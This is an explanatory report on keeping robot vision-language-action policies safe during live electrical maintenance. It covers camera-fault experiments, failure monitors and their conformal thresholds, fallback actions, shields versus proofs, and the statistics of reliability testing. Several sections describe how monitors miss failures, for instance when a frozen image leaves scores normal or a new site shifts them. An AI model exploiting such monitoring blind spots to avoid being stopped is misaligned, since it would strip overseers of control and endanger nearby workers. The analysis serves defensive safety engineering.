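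The table shows π0.5's results on simulated tabletop tasks. Each row covers 150 runs, with the fault present from the start. "Objects disturbed" is the share of runs in which an object other than the target moved more than 2 centimeters. "High force" means more than 100 newtons for at least five control steps in a row (a quarter of a second). "Overspeed" means that a joint exceeded the manufacturer's speed limit.

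| Camera fault | Tasks completed | Objects disturbed | High force | Overspeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera black | 23.3% | 14.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 39.3% | 36.7% | 85.3% |
| Wrist camera black | 21.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% | 38.0% |

A frozen image was far more dangerous than a black one, and it is harder to notice at first. With the wrist camera frozen, the models' commands pointed in almost the same direction as normal for the first second, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds they had almost no relation to the normal commands. This is probably because the image never shows the arm getting closer, so the policy keeps commanding movement that the arm has already made.

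When the wrist camera went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0% of runs and GR00T in 6.7%, about twice the rates with a frozen image. Versions trained without readings of the arm's own position dropped it in 28.7% and 42.7% of runs, respectively. A loose conductor dropped this way could fall onto another terminal.

The team also ran π0.5 on a real arm that had to put a block in a bowl, with ten trials per condition. It succeeded in all ten normal trials, nine when the scene camera was black, five when it was frozen and none when the wrist camera had either fault. In two of the nine successes with the scene camera black, the arm touched something it shouldn't have. Unlike the simulated arm, the real one did not consistently get closer to its joint limits when an image froze.

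Training on faulty images helped but introduced other problems. When Suh and colleagues blacked out a camera in 20% of training samples, success with a frozen scene camera rose from 2.7% to 53.0%. In a version of the model without arm-position readings, training with wrist-camera blackouts reduced overspeed when that camera froze but raised unintended contact from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps. In another experiment, the team replaced the faulty camera's signal inside the model with an average taken from normal images. With the scene camera black, success rose from 22.7% to 64.7%, but the share of runs with disturbed objects doubled to 13.3%, as the model moved more freely without having a better view of the scene.

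Ordinary software could catch a black or frozen camera image before the policy acts on it, by checking for very low brightness or an old timestamp. Suh and colleagues point out that carmakers already treat the integrity of camera data as a safety concern. Brightness and timestamp checks would not catch a dirty lens or a hand covering part of the view.

### Monitors that read the policy

A monitor can also look for signs of trouble in the policy itself. *SAFE* (2025) trains a small network on the numbers a VLA computes internally just before it chooses an action, using recorded runs labeled as successes or failures. During a new run, the network outputs a failure score at every step, and an alarm sounds if the score crosses a threshold. The check adds less than a millisecond per step.

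The usual measure of such a score is ROC-AUC, the probability that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so guessing gives 50%. On simulated tasks that the monitor had not seen in training, SAFE averaged 78%. Methods that check whether the policy's actions are consistent, either with one another or with its previous plan, averaged 62–74%. Most of these methods also need the policy to produce several actions for each decision, and producing ten instead of one made the two models tested 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

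SAFE can raise an alarm early in a run, but in the real-robot failures shown, the alarm came after the policy had stalled or the object had slipped. Its labels are a more basic limitation because they count a run as a failure only if the robot didn't complete the task. A run in which the arm brushed a live terminal and then finished the job would count as a success.

A monitor can instead test how sensitive the policy is to small changes in its parameters. In *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee and Har (2026) made four slightly altered copies of a policy and measured how much their actions disagreed with the original's. They set the alarm threshold using 50 successful runs with objects in their usual places, then moved the objects. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs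 that raised no alarm, was 90%, 79% and 61% in three groups of tasks. Guessing gives 50%, so the monitor was of little use in the third group.

Pre-VLA, the trained action checker described earlier, passed 2% of invalid movement sequences and rejected 4.9% of valid ones. About 5% of the sequences in its original training data were invalid. At that rate, it would reject 49 of the 50 invalid sequences in every 1,000 and about 47 of the 950 valid ones, so nearly half of its rejections would be false alarms. Checking and retrying increased the average time per decision from 0.6 to 1.1 seconds. The checker is also off for the first 20 steps of each run.

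### Asking a vision-language model to foresee danger

A general-purpose vision-language model might recognize a hazard that nobody trained a monitor to detect. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 34,912 images recorded by mobile robots moving among people and obstacles. The models had to label each moment safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. In some versions of the test, they also received speed and laser-distance readings.

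The best accuracy was 73%, but 72% of the images were safe, so a program that always answered "safe" would have done nearly as well. No model in any configuration recognized more than 1.06% of the unsafe moments.

The models were better at warning in advance. The researchers treated "potentially unsafe" as a warning and set a deadline for it based on the time the robot would need to react and brake, plus a margin. They counted a warning as well timed if it came zero to five seconds before that deadline. The recordings contained 86 unsafe events.

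| Model and images per decision | Well timed | Too early | Too late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL, 2 images | 19 | 49 | 11 | 7 |
| InternVL, 6 images | 18 | 51 | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen, 6 images and sensor readings | 15 | 51 | 12 | 8 |

InternVL with six images gave some warning before 84 of the 86 events, but these figures don't include false alarms, and a model that warned constantly would miss no events. Larger current models may do better, though they might take longer to answer. The recordings contain no electrical work, and the labels are based mainly on distance and contact.

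### How conformal prediction sets the threshold

Every monitor that outputs a score needs a threshold. Conformal prediction is a way to choose one that limits false alarms without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Engineers run the robot until they have n successful calibration runs, none of which they used to train the monitor.
2. They record the highest failure score in each run and sort these scores from smallest to largest.
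3. They choose an error limit α and calculate k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. The kth smallest score becomes the threshold. A new run that scores higher triggers an alarm.

With 99 calibration runs and an error limit of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.62, then the threshold is 0.62, and four of the calibration runs scored higher.

This works because the score of a new successful run, if it comes from the same conditions as the 99 calibration runs, is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th to 100th, which has a probability of 5 in 100. Formally, the runs must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change the probabilities.

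The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of calibration runs the engineers might have collected. With 99 runs per set, the true rate varies from set to set around 5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A stricter limit needs more runs, at least 999 for a limit of 0.1%.

A monitor's score usually changes during a job, so SAFE uses a threshold that changes too. At each moment, the threshold is the average score of successful runs at that point plus an allowance. The same kind of guarantee then covers the whole run.

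The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. A monitor that produced random scores would also satisfy it, yet would catch only about 5% of failures. To limit misses, engineers would have to calibrate on dangerous runs instead. With 99 such runs, a threshold at the fifth smallest score would miss at most 5% of new dangerous runs from the same conditions. But engineers would first have to produce those runs, which for live equipment means simulating them.

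### Why the guarantee fails at a new site

The counting argument depends on the new run being equally likely to have any rank. Suppose the engineers calibrated the monitor in clean, well-lit switch rooms, and the next site is dim and dusty. The robot still does the job correctly, but the unfamiliar images add 0.15 to every score. Four of the 99 calibration runs scored above the threshold of 0.62. If another 25 scored above 0.47, runs like all 29 would exceed the threshold at the new site. The false-alarm rate would be about 29%, even though the limit was 5%.

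A change can also lower the scores of failing runs, which is more dangerous because nobody notices the failure. A frozen camera might do this, because a monitor that reads the policy's internal numbers depends on the same outdated image as the policy. The monitor could keep giving normal scores while the arm moves away from the position shown in the image.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) acknowledges that its false-alarm guarantee requires exchangeable runs, and that new tasks are unavailable when engineers calibrate the monitor. This problem affects most practical uses of the method. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested the failure monitor SAFE on a real arm with clutter, changed lighting, new objects and new tasks. It reports F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over nine thresholds. With the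 policy π0, SAFE scored 0.41, while a monitor that always predicted failure would have scored 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed.

Rajaprakash and colleagues improved SAFE's score to 0.54 by adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions to its training and calibration data. They acknowledge that this does not restore the formal guarantee, and that the monitor may still fail under kinds of change they didn't include. A utility could collect calibration runs at each new site with the power off, but it would have to repeat them whenever the lighting, equipment or policy changed.

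### What the robot should do after an alarm

Once a surprise shows that the job plan is wrong, the robot shouldn't simply try again. The Department of Energy (2025) found that workers in an accident at the SLAC laboratory departed from their approved plan several times without stopping to question it. Pre-VLA has a similar weakness, because if it rejects five sequences in a row, it executes the one with the best score instead of stopping. Sun and colleagues designed it this way to keep the robot working, which is reasonable in a simulator but not beside a live conductor.

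For electrical surprises, engineers can write the duty to stop as a rule in temporal logic:

G ( mismatch → (¬contact W reviewed) )

Here "mismatch" is true when a test finds voltage even though every listed source is isolated and locked. The robot then must not touch anything until "reviewed" is true, meaning that an authorized employee has found the missing source and corrected the list. A robot already touching the equipment when the voltage appears can't obey this rule immediately, so it needs a separate fallback action.

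Choosing that action is difficult because stopping can be dangerous. Suppose the robot has disconnected a wire and is holding the loose end. If it retreats the way it came, the wire trails behind the gripper and may touch another terminal, even though the path was clear on the way in. If it lets go, the wire falls. Holding still is probably best, provided the gripper stays closed when it loses power.

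A cover with half its screws removed poses a similar problem. If the robot backs away, the cover can swing onto live parts. The robot can hold the cover in place only until its battery runs out, and a person who comes to help has to approach equipment that the cover no longer protects. Tethering the cover before removing the first screw would let the robot back away safely.

| Response | When it suits | What can go wrong | What the supervisor must do |
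|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | The robot is supporting a part or a wire | The arm sags, or waits too long beside live parts | Respond within a set time and choose the next step |
| Retreat | The gripper is empty and the way out is clear | The arm hits something that has moved | Check how the robot left the equipment |
| Call a person | The sensors work but the situation is unfamiliar | The person is busy, or sees the same faulty image | Understand the scene, then steer the arm or approve a step |
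| Abandon the job | The drawings or the list of sources are wrong | The equipment stays open or out of service | Make the site safe and send a crew |

In the battery tests described earlier, fewer runs were hazardous when the robot retreated than when it stayed in place, but it wasn't gripping anything attached to the equipment. *SAFE* suggests either aborting the task or letting a person take over, but its experiments measure only the alarm, not what happens afterward.

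When an urgent alarm goes off, the robot has to hold or retreat automatically first, and the supervisor can then decide whether to continue. If the supervisor needs ten seconds to look at the screen and understand the scene, an arm moving at 10 centimeters per second travels a meter in that time. The supervisor also needs a separate camera and a display of how old each image is. Otherwise, when a camera freezes, the screen shows a still picture in which nothing looks wrong.

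The false-alarm rate limits how many robots one person can supervise. If a fleet does 1,000 jobs a day and nearly all succeed, a 5% false-alarm rate means about 50 unnecessary calls. At ten minutes each, they take more than eight hours, a full shift for one person. At the 29% rate in the dim-site example, they would take about 48 hours of staff time each day. Robots would wait beside live equipment for someone to become free, and supervisors would be tempted to dismiss alarms without looking.

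Abandoning a job takes the most work, because someone has to go to the site and the robot's record of its condition may be wrong. The crew needs to know which isolation points are locked, which voltage tests are still valid, which fasteners have been removed and what the gripper is holding. The lockout checker already stores the first two, and the robot could log the rest as it works. The crew should still repeat the voltage tests before touching anything, because the robot may have stopped due to an unlisted supply.

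## Which faults would training, shielding and proof each catch on one maintenance job?

On this job, a runtime shield would catch the most faults, but only if it receives a voltage reading from every terminal and has a working sensor for people. Training would make some faults rarer, and a proof could rule out errors in a small part of the software. All three can fail together if they depend on the same wrong reading or the same incomplete list of energy sources. A simple voltage detector with its own wiring may therefore prevent more harm than a better policy.

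### The job

A motor doesn't start because its contactor, the electrically operated switch that turns it on and off, has failed. The robot has to replace the contactor. In a working contactor, a small current through the coil closes the contacts and connects the motor to the main supply, which here is 480 volts. The drawing shows the main supply but omits the coil's 110-volt control supply, which comes from another panel. An electrician is working at the next panel, within reach of the robot's arm.

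This layout is realistic. In a letter, OSHA (1996) discussed motor control centers that had a 480-volt disconnect and 110-volt control power in the same box. The employer knew about the second supply, but cutting it could have stopped hundreds of motors and required eight to ten hours of restarting. OSHA replied that de-energizing the control circuit appeared infeasible, so anyone working on or near it would have to follow the rules for live parts.

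Suppose the robot combines the designs from earlier sections. Its developers trained a vision-language-action model with a penalty for violations. A shield enforces safe distances and the lockout rule. A small safety module chooses the final action, and a verifier has proved that the module never commands contact without a valid voltage test. The list of energy sources, L, contains only the main supply.

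### The wrong breaker

Someone has swapped the labels on two breakers, so the robot opens the one for the neighboring motor. Trying to start the motor would normally reveal the mistake, but this motor's contactor has failed, so it won't start even though its panel is still live. NIOSH's *Electrical Project Supervisor Dies After Contacting An Energized Conductor* describes a 1992 death in a similar panel. A crew energized a new motor starter and its indicator light came on, but the motor didn't start. The supervisor, who had 27 years of experience, sent a coworker for a voltmeter. While waiting, he reached in to trace the wiring and touched a 480-volt lead.

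Training would help catch the wrong-breaker fault only if some simulated breakers had wrong labels and the policy received voltage readings. The shield would block contact if the robot tested the contactor's own terminals and read 480 volts. But if the robot tested just below the breaker it had opened, it would read zero while the contactor was still live. The proof guarantees that the module acts on the test result, regardless of where the robot tested.

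The location of the test also mattered at the Hanford heating unit. Jefferson Lab's *Failure to Identify Secondary Power Source Leads to Worker Exposure to 480V* (2014) reports that the worker read zero at the disconnect and the control panel. He found 480 volts only when he put a meter on a breaker inside the cabinet. A sign warning of the second supply had come off and was lying on the roof. The federal rule for ordinary premises, which FindLaw reproduces, requires testing the parts employees will be exposed to, including for voltage fed back from unrelated circuits.

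None of the three methods would keep the neighboring motor running. The breaker's label matched the instruction, so opening it broke no rule.

### A charged capacitor

Suppose the panel also contains a 100-microfarad capacitor charged to 680 volts, the peak of a 480-volt supply. It stores about 23 joules (½CV²). Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, gives a threshold of 0.25 joules for capacitors at 400 volts or more. It also reports that the US electrical code requires capacitors of up to 1,000 volts to fall to 50 volts or less within a minute of disconnection. A "bleed" resistor usually drains the charge. If the resistor only just meets the limit, the voltage after t seconds is

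V(t) = 680 × e^(−t/23)

If a robot reached the terminals after 20 seconds, about 285 volts and 4 joules would remain, still above the magazine's one-joule threshold for that voltage. Virginia Tech's safety guidance requires the discharge to take no longer than people need to reach the terminals, but a fast robot could reach them sooner than the panel's designer expected anyone to.

Training could teach the robot to wait for the capacitor to discharge, if the simulator models the charge. The shield could enforce the wait by forbidding contact until a minute has passed and the voltage has fallen below 50 volts. A verifier could prove that the shield follows this rule. But the timer alone does not protect the robot if the resistor that drains the capacitor has failed, so safety then depends on the voltage reading. Some detectors respond only to alternating current and would miss the steady voltage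 on a capacitor.

If the robot discharges the capacitors itself, it has to test all of them again afterwards. EFCOG, a group of US Energy Department contractors, notes that improper discharging can move charge from one capacitor to another.

### A live neighboring terminal

Suppose the robot has isolated the main supply correctly and tested the power terminals. The coil terminals, a centimeter or two away, still carry 110 volts from the undocumented supply. As in the pump cabinet example, the lockout rule permits contact because that supply isn't in L. The proof remains valid because the module is following the rule. Training helps little because live and dead terminals look the same.

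People make similar mistakes. *Electrician trainee fatally electrocuted at commercial job site* (2026), a report from the Kentucky injury research center KIPRC, describes a trainee who was wiring new, de-energized light fixtures. He opened a connection to the existing lights by mistake, removed the insulating caps without testing, and touched a 277-volt wire.

The shield works much better under the stricter rule from that example, which requires a test of each conductor. The shield then keeps the gripper away from the coil terminals while the robot loosens the power wires. When the robot is about to disconnect the coil, the test detects 110 volts and the job stops. This works only if the shield's map includes the coil terminals, which a bundle of wires could hide.

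### A frozen camera image

A camera may freeze while the robot is carrying the old contactor out of the panel. Suh and colleagues tested faults that began after the gripper had closed. When the scene camera froze, π0.5 completed 6.7% of its simulated tasks, and a joint exceeded its speed limit in 41.3% of runs. When the wrist camera froze, it completed 69.3% of tasks, and a joint exceeded the limit in 6.7% of runs.

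Training on faulty images reduces some of these failures and increases others, as described earlier. The shield can limit the arm's speed using the joint sensors, which don't depend on the camera, and can keep the arm away from terminals mapped beforehand. It can't avoid a loose wire or the electrician's hand if it gets their positions from the frozen image. The proof covers every output of the large model, including outputs based on an old image, but the safety module still needs current distance readings. Protection therefore depends on whether the shield and the module have a sensor that the freeze doesn't affect.

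Policies normally act on slightly old images, so engineers also have to choose carefully how to detect a freeze. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the policy takes 100 milliseconds to compute a sequence of actions, then executes one every 20 milliseconds. If it executes 25 actions before it uses a new image, the last is based on an image 580 milliseconds old. An arm moving at 10 centimeters per second travels nearly 6 centimeters in that time. A limit on how old the image behind each action can be would have to allow for this delay, so the timestamp check described earlier would reveal a freeze sooner.

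### The electrician reaches in

A shield can protect people through speed and separation monitoring, which stops the robot before a person gets too close. Gao and colleagues explain that the required distance accounts for the movement of the person and the robot, the reaction and stopping times, and measurement error. Suppose the electrician's hand moves at 2 meters per second and the robot takes 0.15 seconds to detect it and stop. The hand covers 30 centimeters in that time, so the arm has to begin stopping while the hand is more than 30 centimeters away. Someone working at the next panel would often be closer than that, so the robot would rarely be able to work.

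Training could make the arm less likely to move toward people if the simulator includes people who reach in unexpectedly. A proof needs a limit on how people can move. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers often weaken the requirement to "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count unavoidable violations caused by others. A proof of this weaker requirement could still hold if the electrician's hand hit the arm.

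Stopping the arm also doesn't protect the electrician from the panel the robot has opened, because the electrician could still touch the live coil terminal. The specification therefore needs a rule about the open panel, such as requiring a barrier until every exposed conductor has tested dead. Cutting the power after contact may be too late. In the accident NIOSH investigated, a helper about 6 feet from the panel immediately turned off the main switch, but the supervisor died.

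### An ambiguous instruction

The instruction is "replace the contactor in panel 4", but the panel has two contactors, one for each direction of the motor. Both have tested dead, so removing either one satisfies every safety rule. The robot replaces the working one and reports that the job is complete. When power returns, the motor still doesn't start in the direction that failed, and someone may open the energized panel to find out why, as the supervisor did in 1992.

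Training may not make the policy follow the wording of an instruction more closely. Gao and colleagues report that models tested on LIBERO-Plus responded weakly to changes in how instructions were worded, which suggests that they often ignore instructions. The shield would allow the robot to replace either contactor, and the proof can't establish which one the person meant, so the specification has to identify the contactor uniquely.

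The robot could also ask which contactor to replace. In KnowNo, a method Gao and colleagues describe, a language model scores the possible actions and conformal prediction sets a cutoff. If the two contactors scored 0.5 and 0.4 and the cutoff was 0.2, both would pass and the robot would ask. If only one passed, the robot would go ahead with that one. Like the failure monitors' guarantee, KnowNo's may not hold at a new site, and it doesn't cover physical safety.

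### How the methods compare

| | Safe reinforcement learning | Runtime shield | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of guarantee | At best, a limit on average violations | Every action obeys the rules, if the model and readings are right | The network obeys the rule for every input in the stated range |
| What engineers must specify | A cost for each hazard, and a simulator that includes it | Rules, a model of the robot's motion and a fallback action | Rules and an input range, plus a model of motion to cover the whole loop |
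| What the robot must sense | Whatever distinguishes safe from unsafe situations | Distances, voltage and people, throughout the job | Every quantity in the rules, once it is at work |
| Computing cost | Often millions of simulated steps before use, no extra cost afterwards | From under a millisecond to hundreds of milliseconds per check | From under a second to hours before use, rising steeply with network size |
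| Effect on task success | Little or no loss in some household simulations | Anything from a large gain to a large loss | None from the proof itself, but the network must be small |
| Typical way of failing | A rare fatal event fits within the average limit | A wrong reading makes a dangerous action look safe, or the robot gets stuck | The proof is correct but the rule omits the hazard |

Krasowski and colleagues classify methods by whether their safety guarantees are soft, probabilistic or hard, which doesn't match the table's columns exactly. A shield based on a trained network may offer no hard guarantee. Training can have a hard guarantee if a verified shield blocks unsafe actions throughout. A hard guarantee requires a model that covers every safety-relevant part of the robot and its surroundings, and the contactor job has no such model as long as the control supply is missing from the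 list.

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) finds that the methods with the strongest guarantees are the hardest to apply to large systems. Monitoring a robot while it works gives weaker assurance, but researchers have used it on real one-armed and two-armed robots. The survey finds no way of writing specifications that handles both chance and incomplete observation. The contactor job involves both, since tests sometimes fail and voltage is invisible.

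Researchers disagree about how strong the guarantee should be. Krasowski and colleagues argue that hard guarantees are necessary where failures are disastrous, as in energy grids and human–robot collaboration. They see soft methods as promising where unsafe actions do little damage. In *Risk-Aware Robotics* (2024), Akella, Dixit and colleagues warn that planning for the worst case can make a robot too cautious to be useful, while averages overlook rare harm. They favor measures of the worst few percent of outcomes, such as conditional value at risk. Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to progress by accepting weaker guarantees in return for methods that work on larger systems.

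Krasowski and colleagues have the stronger case on the rule against touching untested terminals, because a voltage test is quick and a mistake can be fatal. Measures of the worst outcomes suit decisions such as how fast to move near a loose wire, where a strict worst-case limit might stop the robot from working.

### Combining the methods

Krasowski and colleagues tested shields during training on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor. Every version with a hard guarantee stayed safe, and penalizing the policy whenever the shield intervened improved training. Replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than choosing the nearest safe action, as retreating did in the battery tests described earlier. The physics of both tasks is well understood, which is not true of a panel full of loose wires.

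*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) also uses shields during both training and operation. One of them, a trained network with no formal guarantee, still greatly reduced violations during training. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines all three methods. Reinforcement learning sets the shield's parameters, and the shield keeps the structure of a quadratic program so that a verifier can check it. On benchmark tasks, this shield intervened less than the alternatives and needed much less computation per step than a conventional predictive filter. The paper leaves uncertain systems and real robots to future work.

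On the contactor job, training could reduce how often the shield interrupts the robot, and a proof could rule out programming errors in the lockout rule, but neither would add the missing supply to L.

### Faults that defeat all three

A short calculation shows why shared faults matter so much. Let p be the probability that the policy attempts a dangerous contact during a job, and s the probability that the shield misses it for an unrelated reason. Let c be the probability of a fault that defeats both, such as a missing supply. The probability of a dangerous contact is then

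P = c + (1 − c) × p × s

Suppose p is 1 in 100, while s and c are each 1 in 1,000. P is then 0.00101, and the shared fault, c, accounts for 99% of it. If better training makes p ten times smaller, P falls only to 0.001001. Even if a proof reduced s to zero, P would still be 0.001.

A missing supply is only one such fault. Gao and colleagues point out that an outdated position estimate can mislead both the planner and the shield, and that both can fail if they share a processor, memory or power supply. On this job, a detector with a flat battery would also give the policy, the shield and the verified module the same false zero reading.

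### Safeguards that don't learn

An independent safeguard needs its own sensor and its own way of stopping the arm. One option is a voltage probe, connected directly to the arm's motor controller, that touches each terminal before the gripper does. The arm can't advance unless the probe has just passed a check on a known live source and then reads zero at the terminal. The probe doesn't need a drawing or a list. If every shared fault in the calculation were a missing supply, and the probe missed one live terminal in 100, c would fall to 0.00001 and P to about 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000 jobs.

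A door interlock that disconnects the panel's main supply would protect against the wrong-breaker mistake, but it wouldn't disconnect a control supply fed from another panel. The Code of Federal Regulations doesn't allow interlocks to replace lockout, so an employer could use one only as an additional safeguard. The motor starter, which contains the contactor, can't serve as the isolation point either, because OSHA (1991) considers it a control device.

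Virginia Tech requires equipment that stores more than 5 joules to have a mechanical device that discharges it when someone opens the normal access port. People must be able to see that the device works. Such a device would discharge the 23-joule capacitor even if the bleed resistor had failed and the robot's timer was wrong.

A laser scanner with its own stop circuit could protect the electrician from the arm, but engineers have to choose the type of stop. Gao and colleagues describe three categories in the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts motor power immediately, category 1 stops the motion first and then cuts power, and category 2 stops the motion and keeps power on. Emergency stops must generally be category 0 or 1. A robot holding the old contactor above live terminals could drop it when the power is cut, so the arm needs brakes and a gripper that stays closed without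 power.

None of these devices would reveal that the robot had chosen the wrong contactor. The electrician could prevent that mistake by attaching a coded tag to the failed contactor, and the robot would have to scan the tag before loosening the first screw.

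## How much testing would show that dangerous failures are rare enough?

If a robot completes n independent jobs without a dangerous failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence only that such failures occur in at most about 3/n of jobs. Showing by testing alone that dangerous failures occur less than once per million hours would take about three million failure-free hours. Robot experiments often have between 10 and 60 trials. Prior evidence, deliberate searches for failures and simulation can reduce the testing needed, but each adds an assumption that is hard to check for the rarest failures.

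### What a clean record shows

Suppose a robot fails dangerously with probability p on each job, and the jobs are independent. The chance that it completes n jobs without a dangerous failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

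| Jobs without a dangerous failure | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 18 | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The humanoid that Liu and colleagues tested at two switches never operated the wrong one in 12 attempts, but a robot that operated the wrong switch one time in five could have produced the same record. The 18 collision-free runs of FEARL's shielded robot are consistent with a collision rate of up to 15%. Corsi and colleagues write that testing cannot feasibly establish "five nines", or 99.999% reliability. Establishing it would take 300,000 runs without a failure, which is nearly three years of continuous work at five minutes a run.

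A 95% confidence level means that if the true rate of dangerous failures were above the bound, the robot would have less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a dangerous failure. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the robot is safe enough, because that probability also depends on what engineers believed before the test.

One dangerous failure raises the bound from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If a team fixes the fault and drops the failure from its record, it has a new system and has to start counting again.

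### Targets for dangerous failures per hour

Functional safety engineering deals with control systems that people rely on to prevent injury. Its general standard, IEC 61508, and the machinery standard ISO 13849 set targets for individual safety functions, such as stopping an arm when a person comes near. For functions in frequent or continuous use, the targets limit dangerous failures per hour. IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to 4), and ISO 13849 has five performance levels (PL a to e).

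If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which gives a bound of about 3/T. The last column below assumes 100 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Level that requires this | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 100 robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100,000 | SIL 1, PL b | 300,000 | 1.5 years |
| Below 1 in 1 million | SIL 2, PL d | 3 million | 15 years |
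| Below 1 in 10 million | SIL 3, PL e | 30 million | 150 years |
| Below 1 in 100 million | SIL 4 | 300 million | 1,500 years |

A robot also has to fail much less often than the target rate to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate were one per million hours, it would complete three million hours without a failure only 5% of the time. A robot that failed a tenth as often would pass 74% of the time.

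Testing the whole machine against these targets would take centuries, so engineers normally calculate hardware failure rates from records of components such as relays and sensors, and follow strict development procedures to keep errors out of software. A learned policy has no such component records, and nobody wrote its behavior line by line.

### The limit described in 1993

The classic account of this problem is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993). Its example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

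Software fails because it handles some inputs wrongly, not because it wears out as a relay does. Butler and Finelli explain that its failures seem random because its surroundings supply those inputs unpredictably. The same is true of a trained network, and every robot running the same network mishandles the same inputs.

They also rejected the popular shortcut of fixing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement. In one experiment, removing six faults reduced the chance of failure per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. On that trend, the program would meet the target after programmers removed 23 faults, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

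The one exception Butler and Finelli found is a system that makes few decisions, each of which engineers can test quickly. If it makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. A policy that chooses movements many times a second doesn't qualify, but a voltage detector might.

### How researchers evaluate robot policies now

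*Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that manipulation studies often run only 10–60 trials and frequently omit any statement of statistical validity. Some recent papers do quantify their uncertainty. *SHAPE* (2026) gives exact 95% intervals for success rates over 60 trials, 20 on each of three tasks. *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) reports that a robot assembled a gear in 25 of 30 trials, with an interval of 66–93%. The best competing method succeeded in 11 of 30, with an interval of 22–55%.

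Thirty trials were therefore enough to rank those two methods. Smaller differences take many more trials to detect, and Gao and colleagues calculate that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a stricter practice at the Toyota Research Institute. The team there runs 50 trials per task on real robots and 200 in simulation, in random order and without telling evaluators which policy is running. It warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

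Researchers can reduce the number of trials with a sequential test, which lets them stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Gao and colleagues describe one that reduces trials by up to 32%. Scoring partial progress instead of plain success or failure reduces them more. In an example from the survey, establishing a difference takes 80 pass-or-fail trials but only 18 trials with graded scores.

These methods compare success rates, and *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) states that its improvements in task success are not safety guarantees. A developer could also measure safety on a scale, for example by recording how close the arm came to a live part on each job and estimating how often it would come closer than the minimum allowed distance. But the estimate would cover only failures that develop gradually, not contact with a terminal that an undocumented power supply has made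 live.

### Why trials count for less than their number

The 3/n bound requires independent trials, but robot trials usually share a room, an operator or an arrangement of equipment. Liu and colleagues ran six attempts from each of two standing positions, using one model of the scene for each position. If the layout alone determined whether the robot hit the wrong switch, the 12 attempts would count as only two independent trials, and the bound would be 78% instead of 22%.

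The right figure probably lies between these. A common rough correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of trials per layout and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With six trials per layout, a correlation of only 0.2 halves the effective number of trials. The 12 attempts would then count as six independent ones, with a bound of 39%. To show that a robot can handle unfamiliar cabinets, developers have to count the cabinets tested rather than the attempts.

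A bound on the failure rate applies only to sites like those tested. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 jobs without a dangerous failure at sites where electricians have checked every drawing. The 95% upper bound on its dangerous failure rate at such sites is 0.1%. If one in 20 ordinary sites has an undocumented power supply, and the robot touches a live part at half of those, its dangerous failure rate on ordinary jobs is 2.5%.

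When an operator corrects the arm, nobody sees what the policy would have done. Salako and Muhammad (2026) describe the same problem with driverless cars in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. If a monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, the braking may or may not have been necessary. To find out, engineers must use data recorded before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also need to know which kind of error occurred, because a needless stop and a missed hazard have very different consequences. Salako and Muhammad show that assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from records without this detail, even when they try to use them cautiously.

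Retraining the policy in a software update changes its parameters, so the earlier trials tested a different function. The new version may be worse at ordinary work. He, Tian and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with a small classifier in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. They kept the number of training examples fixed but covered ten kinds of rare case instead of one, which left less variety in the ordinary cases. Accuracy on the nine added kinds rose from 45% to 77%, while accuracy on ordinary cases fell from 92% to 71%.

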